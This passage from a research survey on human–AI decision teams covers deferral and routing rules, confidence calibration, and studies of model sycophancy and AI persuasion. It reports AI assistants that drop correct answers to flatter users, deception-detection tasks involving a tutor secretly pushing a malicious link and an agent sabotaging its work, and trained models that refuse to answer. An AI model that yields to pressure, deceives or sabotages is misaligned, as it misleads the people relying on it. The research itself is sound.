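A model can also help by showing the person what an existing recommendation has left out. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this. For example, a vision program may estimate the risk of heart disease from an X-ray while the doctor also has a written report. The language model lists findings from the report that should change the doctor's decision, given the program's estimate.

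Guo and colleagues measure a finding's value by how much it could improve decisions:

complementary value = best expected result with the recommendation and the findings − best expected result with the recommendation alone

A finding that strongly predicts heart disease has no value by this measure if the recommendation already reflects it fully.

To train the model, Guo and colleagues had a language model list the findings in past reports. They estimated how these findings and the recommendation together predicted the true outcome. For each past case, they picked the smallest set of findings that would most improve on the recommendation, and trained the model to produce that set. Further training rewarded the model for useful findings, but not for findings that weren't in the text.

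In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Each conversation came with a recommendation based on ratings from one demographic group. Each person judged 28 conversations, seven with each of four kinds of help.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings from an earlier method | 48.0% |
| Direct prediction from a trained model | 48.2% |
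| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The direct prediction didn't help people, even though it contained the most useful information about the right answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need information in a form they can interpret before they can use it. The findings came from text that participants could already read, so they seem to have helped by drawing attention to what mattered.

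An accuracy of about 50% on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of all the raters, but people can reasonably disagree about what is toxic. The experiment compared different kinds of help for people, so it doesn't show that the team beat the best model working alone.

Two physicians who examined a few heart cases found most of the suggested findings medically sensible, but in one case the model missed a patient's history of heart problems. The method also discards rare findings because it can't estimate their value reliably, and some may matter a great deal to a specialist. As with learning to defer, developers need to repeat the estimates if the recommending system changes.

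### Routing 1,886 questions

Xu and colleagues tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the model's answer. Three to five people from an online pool of 420 fact-checkers also answered each question. They could search the web but had no help from the study's model.

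The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the model was already right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the rules on the other 952. The people's majority answer was right on 49.9% of these 952 questions, and the model's answer was right on 68.9%.

The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions (h), so always choosing the right answer when either had it could have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%. One of them used the people's answer only if their confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another. Another used it only if the model's confidence was below a threshold and no higher than the people's. All the rules used the model's answer for roughly 93% to 99% of questions.

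The gain of 0.4 points is four more right answers out of 952, three of them from a single set of factual questions. The study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had about a 5% probability of detecting an effect of this size.

They also tried giving people more help on 191 questions where the model was least confident. A new group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone was right on 37.7% of the 122 of these questions that were in the test set.

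| Low-confidence questions | People alone | People who saw two answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| The 46 the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| The 76 the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

These are averages for individuals. By majority vote, the rise was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%. About two thirds of the individual gain came from questions the model got right, and the gain on the others could easily be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Adding this help to the routing rules didn't raise the best result on the full test set above 69.3%.

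In another kind of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those where the model was unsure. This seemed to help with factual questions that require several searches, but it failed on every low-confidence deception question in the test set. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten smaller questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

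Specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors, especially on graduate-level science questions. The model's training data may also have included some of the public questions, which would make its lead over people larger than it would be on new questions.

### Calibrated confidence that can't find the errors

Routing needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. On the three deception tasks, GPT-5-mini was right 76.8% of the time. If every answer had a confidence score of 76.8%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold on those scores could only send every conversation to people or send none.

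Researchers use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than a coin toss.

Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting GPT-5-mini's confidence. On 191 questions from all eight sources, the best had an AUROC of 0.81. On the deception tasks, all 39 scored about 0.5. In one of these tasks, judging whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident.

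Calibration can't fix this problem, because the usual methods only rescale the scores. They may turn 95% into 77%, but they don't move wrong answers below right ones. Shi and colleagues found that better calibration did not necessarily help identify more errors, and their best routers averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

Even when a confidence score identifies the model's errors, a person may not be able to correct them. On the 122 low-confidence questions, both the model and people were right far less often than usual. Low confidence often marks questions that are hard for everyone, and sending these to a person gains little.

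The kind of question might be a better guide. In one deception task, people tended to detect when an assistant was manipulating the user, such as by steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the model tended to detect technical threats, such as suspicious links. A rule could send suspected manipulation to people and technical threats to the model. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the answers afterwards, so a rule based on them would need testing on new conversations.

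### What no rule can guarantee

Better confidence scores would not remove every obstacle. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which every party gives a perfectly calibrated probability. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into one answer, without any other information about the case or any record of how the parties' answers relate to each other.

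Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party on any task. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. It may depart from that party only when another party is certain, giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Any other rule will do worse on some tasks than every party alone.

An example with 20 loan applicants illustrates the problem. The officer and the model each give a probability that an applicant will repay.

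| Officer's probability | Model's probability | Applicants | Number who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 8 | 4 |

The officer and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the ten applicants the officer gave an 80% chance of repaying, eight repaid, and of the ten she gave a 40% chance, four repaid. The same is true of the model. If each predicts repayment whenever the probability is above 50%, each is correct for 14 of the 20 applicants, or 70%.

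Now suppose the bank follows whichever party is more confident. When they disagree, one gives an 80% chance of repayment and the other a 60% chance of default, so the bank predicts repayment. It is wrong all four times, and the team is right about only 12 applicants, or 60%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

Each party's 80% is correct on average but misleading when the other party disagrees. A bank that had kept records of both parties' predictions could discover this and predict default whenever they disagree. It would then be right about 16 applicants, or 80%. The same rule might do badly for other applicants.

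The theorem rules out a guarantee for every task, but a particular rule may still work well on many tasks. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to get a guarantee. The first requires the parties' errors to be independent, which no one can ensure for a person and a model. If they are, combining the answers can reliably improve accuracy, as when many jurors who are each more often right than wrong take a majority vote. The second is to learn from records of both parties' predictions and the true outcomes, as learning to defer does.

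The exception for certainty also suggests a way to divide the work. One party makes the decisions, and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes, such as a maze route that crosses a wall. A probability of 95% isn't enough for a guarantee, because that estimate may be much too high when the other party disagrees.

### Using a model with no record

A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but may need years to run them and find out how good the predictions were. Byun and Wilder showed when a forecaster can still benefit from such a model. They also extend their approach to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run an experiment.

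Their rule calculates a cautious range for the chance of success, based on the least she is willing to assume about the model. Suppose the experiment is worth running if this chance is at least 30%. If the bottom of the range is 30% or higher, she should run it, and if the top is 30% or lower, she should not. Otherwise she should follow her own judgement. When her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the rule does at least as well on average as her judgement alone.

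The possible gain shrinks quickly if the errors are positively correlated. For numerical forecasts, the largest reduction in average squared error that she can guarantee is

(δ × v − γ)² / variance of the model's forecasts

where δ is the smallest covariance she assumes between the model's forecasts and the truth, v is the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise, and γ is the largest covariance she allows between the two parties' errors. The formula applies only if δ × v is larger than γ. With δ = 0.5 and v = 0.4, δ × v is 0.2. If γ rises from 0 to 0.1, the guaranteed gain falls by three quarters, and at 0.2 nothing is left.

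Byun and Wilder measured these correlations for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On a set of real forecasting questions, the correlation between people's and the model's errors was 0.96. Prompting the model to take a contrarian view lowered it to 0.50, but combining the forecasts still reduced squared error only from 0.154 to 0.153. On 43 social-science experiments, the same prompt changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The combined forecasts then had about 6% less squared error than people's forecasts alone after calibration.

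### Where deferral has worked

Routing has been more accurate than either people or the model alone when researchers had good records of each. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the model was right on 87.7% of sentences and people on 80.6%, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite. Routing between them reached 89.3%. The 80.6% is higher than the average for individual reviewers, presumably because it combines several people's ratings. The gain of 1.6 percentage points over the model is modest, but four times as large as the gain on the wider range of tasks that Xu and colleagues studied.

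Gains have been larger in medical screening. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or the clinicians'. To train it, a hospital needs the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past patient. CoDoC doesn't need the scans, so a hospital can add it to a model that an outside company built.

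Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the usual British procedure for breast screening, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. At the same rate of missed cancers, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models they tested.

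Screening suits this kind of rule because hospitals see many similar cases and often learn the true diagnosis later. However, Dvijotham and colleagues used past scans, which clinicians had read without knowing that a rule would choose between their answers and a model's. In practice, clinicians would mostly see the scans the rule sent them, and their accuracy on these could change.

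## When should the model change its answer because a person disagrees?

Routing keeps the person's answer and the model's separate, but in a conversation the person sees the model's answer and may object, and the model then has to answer again. The model is now receiving advice, so it too can over-rely, by dropping a right answer because the person objects, or under-rely, by keeping a wrong answer after the person has offered the right one.

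### Measuring how a model takes advice

The two measures for people, RAIR and RSR, have mirror images for the model:

- Switch rate = human-only cases in which the model changes to the person's right answer / all human-only cases
- Hold rate = model-only cases in which the model keeps its right answer / all model-only cases

If the team uses the model's answer at the end of the conversation, and nobody changes an answer on which both agreed, then

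team accuracy = both right + h × switch rate + m × hold rate

Suppose the loan officer and the model each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly, with independent errors. They disagree about 32 applicants, and each time she tells the model that it is wrong. A model that always yields has a switch rate of 1 and a hold rate of 0. It corrects its error in the 16 cases where only she is right, but it also gives up its correct answer in the 16 cases where only the model is right. The team is then right about 80 applicants (the 64 that both judged correctly plus the 16 that only she did), the same as the officer alone. A model that never yields also leaves the team at 80, because it keeps the 16 errors she could have corrected. As with RAIR and RSR, the team gets more than 80 right only if the switch and hold rates add up to more than 1.

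Giving in to a person who disagrees lowers the team's accuracy more when the model is better. In the earlier example of a doctor with 60% accuracy and a model with 90%, the team reached 82.8% when the doctor weighed the model's answers herself. If she instead challenges every answer she disagrees with, and the model always gives in, the team's accuracy falls to 60%. She also ends up thinking that the model agreed with her.

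Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a person at the expense of being right. Many tests of it count only the right answers a model drops, so a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score. Other tests count every change of answer, so they treat a corrected mistake as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses two terms from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark. Changes from right to wrong are "regressive sycophancy", and changes from wrong to right are "progressive sycophancy", which the paper notes are not clearly errors. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of nearly 58% on mathematical and medical questions, but most of those changes were from wrong to right.

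A model that drops a well-supported answer because a user typed "wrong" has made a poor decision, even if the user turns out to be right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a change by the support available when the model made it, because the model has no answer key. *In Search of Verifiability* raises the same objection to grading people by outcome.

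An objection without reasons can still be evidence, though. If the officer is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, and their errors are independent, the model should switch to the officer's answer whenever they disagree and it has no other evidence. But a chatbot usually can't determine whether the person objecting is right 90% of the time or 40%.

### Early tests of "Are you sure?"

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked each one questions from five standard sets, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised when challenged and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants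 sometimes abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

In another 2023 study, by Laban and colleagues, ten models changed their answers 46% of the time on average across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. Developers often train assistants on people's choices between pairs of replies, usually through a preference model that learns to predict those choices. In 15,000 such pairs, a match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The researchers also had a language model write convincing replies that agreed with common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated these above a short, truthful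 correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Later work supports a link between giving in to objections and the training that follows the initial stage, when a model only learns to predict text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages. Models fresh from the initial stage rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering and agreeable (*Measuring Sycophancy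 of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, 2025).

### Overconfident and too easily swayed

A model can hold too firmly to its first answer and still change it too readily when criticized. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave models two possible latitudes for a city and asked which was right. They then told each model that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or no visible answer. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its advice and accuracy freely. They also showed the model its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

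The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. When its first answer was visible and the adviser's answer was hidden, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched answers in 39% of trials if its first answer was visible and in 85% if it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues compared these changes with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine the model's initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The chance that the model is right should fall to

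(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The model should therefore become less confident but keep its answer. On a question with two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far more readily than this rule justifies.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should keep its answer if confidence is above | Usually kept its answer only if confidence was above |
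|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer it held with 70% confidence when an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers and so provided no information. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

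In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer stays visible, so the two biases push its confidence in opposite directions. When Gemma's first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, its final confidence was about 9 points too high on average. Even if the biases partly cancel on average, many individual answers can still be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found similar biases in larger models, including GPT-4o. However, the advice in their experiments came with a stated accuracy, which a human user's advice rarely does.

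### What the 2026 models do

Newer models differ widely in how readily they yield. Shapira and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim that contradicted the answer each model would otherwise give. In one comparison, half the claims were right and half were wrong. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the prompt attributed the claim to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also passed up many corrections that it had good reason to accept.

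These averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't give separate switch and hold rates. They do show that resistance to users can be part of a general resistance to new information.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers to please the user. They told the models that either the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, and that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. These results suggest that models give a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence, whatever part approval played in their training.

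How often a model changes its answer also depends on the form of the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each conversation was paired with one that left out the user's objection, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked twice. On moral questions, some models moved most when a user stated the opposite opinion, and others when a user merely disputed the answer. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a single "sycophancy score" would hide the difference. When a user gave a fairly confident opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did with no objection, compared with only 5 points more often after a mild challenge.

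Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after an opposing opinion and 65 after a mild challenge. It often did so by reworking the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones after an opposing opinion, by about 16 points, and most of its changes came without any visible calculation. When either model changed its answer, a user could have looked for new calculations as a sign of whether the change was a correction or a mistake.

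When the researchers inserted a full, correct derivation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model rarely changed that answer when challenged. A derivation with a planted error also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong answer under a bare challenge, though it still often found the error. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning before replying, so the results may underestimate how well models do when they have time to check.

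Groups can sway a model further. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models dropped 62.9% of their right answers and held 37.1%. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. The hold and correction rates add up to 0.89, slightly less than the 1 expected from models that followed their peers at random. This may be partly because the questions a model first got wrong were harder and the peers gave no reasons. Results varied greatly across the four models.

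### Training for both

If training to reduce sycophancy only rewards a model for keeping its right answers when users object, the model can do well by never changing its answer, without learning to judge objections.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in four small open models. They recorded how often a model dropped a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, gave in to unsupported suggestions 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers in response to evidence about 50 points less often. Training it only to accept evidence often had the reverse effect. Training on both kinds of example helped, but for every model, the two abilities still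 did not improve together on at least one of four datasets.

The same study found that models can rely too little on users. Before any extra training, all four models corrected fewer of their errors when the note began "I think" than when the same content appeared as a reference note. A person who supplies good evidence may therefore do better to name its source.

Resisting and accepting corrections also seem hard to separate inside the models. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of connections that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Instructing a model not to defer to the user similarly made it less willing to follow a credible source.

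Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, developed a training method that rewards both. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the researchers have a model write several different replies, some inclined to accept the other's answer and some to resist it. Each reply leads to further replies, so the discussion branches like a tree. The score of a reply is

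score = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0 + the scores of all direct replies to it

Suppose one reply rejects a wrong suggestion, repeats the right answer, and leads to two more right answers, for a score of 3. Another reply accepts the wrong suggestion and leads to one right answer, for a score of 1. Training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring reply. The examples include equal numbers of cases where the better reply rejects the suggestion and where it accepts it, so the model can't do well by always rejecting or always accepting.

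The researchers compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. Half the test cases included a challenge to a right answer, and the other half included a correction to a wrong one.

| Training | Mistral 7B: right answers kept | Mistral 7B: corrections accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 70B: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
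| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Mistral's hold and switch rates add up to 0.91 without extra training and 0.87 after training only to resist. Resist-only training moved the model from yielding too much to yielding too little, but did not make it better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Balanced training raised the sum to 1.12 for Mistral and from 1.16 to 1.49 for the larger Llama model. Resist-only training did not help Llama keep its right answers, perhaps because some versions learned to refuse to answer.

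Balanced training also kept the larger model's accuracy at about 73% when the challenge was only "Are you sure?". Without this training, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the challenge.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used several features of the discussion to predict when a trained model would change its answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one alone predicted nearly 96% of its decisions, whereas how confident each party sounded made no significant difference. Choosing by plausibility is sensible for trivia but may work less well when a person has information the model lacks. For example, a nurse who says that a patient has already had a certain drug may be right even if the records make it look unlikely. A model that judges only by plausibility would reject her correction in the cases where she has the most to add.

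The researchers also paired a strong model with a weaker one and had them answer trivia questions separately, then discuss them. Without special training, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first, because that model was also the first to hear the other's view. When the strong model went first, the weaker one often persuaded it to abandon correct answers. Balanced training of the strong model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74% and made the order matter much less. A strong model trained only to resist did badly in a team because it always disagreed and sometimes refused to answer.

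The study did not test teams of people and models. A model that gains from debating another model may not gain as much from debating a person, who may object without giving reasons or lose patience after one exchange. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of sycophancy also rarely ask users what they think of a model's replies.

### Disagreeing with a decision and carrying it out

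A model can do what a person wants without changing its answer. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will default, and the loan officer decides to lend anyway. The model can draft the approval letter and still report that it expects a default. If it instead changes its prediction to match her decision, a second reviewer won't see that they disagreed, and the bank's records will no longer show how often the model was right when the officer overruled it.

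Developers' published rules for their models make a similar distinction. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. In an example from Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. Neither company requires its models to carry out every user decision, since both set limits on harmful requests.

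Most tests of models under challenge can't detect this difference because they require only a final answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they can observe what a model states, but not whether it has changed its belief or only says it has. They leave open whether models have beliefs at all. They also warn that training a model to resist persuasion could make it more stubborn and harder to control. Keeping facts separate from decisions would reduce that risk in principle, but they trained on trivia questions, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that holds firm on facts would still follow instructions.

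### Could a firm model talk people out of right answers?

A model that keeps its answer may also argue for it, and a person who was right may give in. This would lower the person's RSR, just as a persuasive explanation can. This is a serious concern because models argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

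The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own, which also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

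False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. If the same holds when a model defends a wrong answer, it could talk a person out of a right one. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a doctor could change a patient's diagnosis the same day, before the effect faded.

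However, the study did not test whether people give up right answers, because policy proposals can't be scored as right or wrong. The researchers told the AI systems to argue for an assigned side. A model that keeps an answer because it is probably right has a different task, and its arguments could correct at least as many people as they mislead. The experiments also didn't measure what happens when a person challenges a model's factual answer and the model must decide whether to change it.

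The results still give developers a reason to have a model keep its answer without pressing the person to accept it. The model could say once that it disagrees, give its best piece of checkable evidence, and leave the decision to the person. Shorter replies would probably reduce the pressure on the person but not remove it, since the AI limited to short, slow replies was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.
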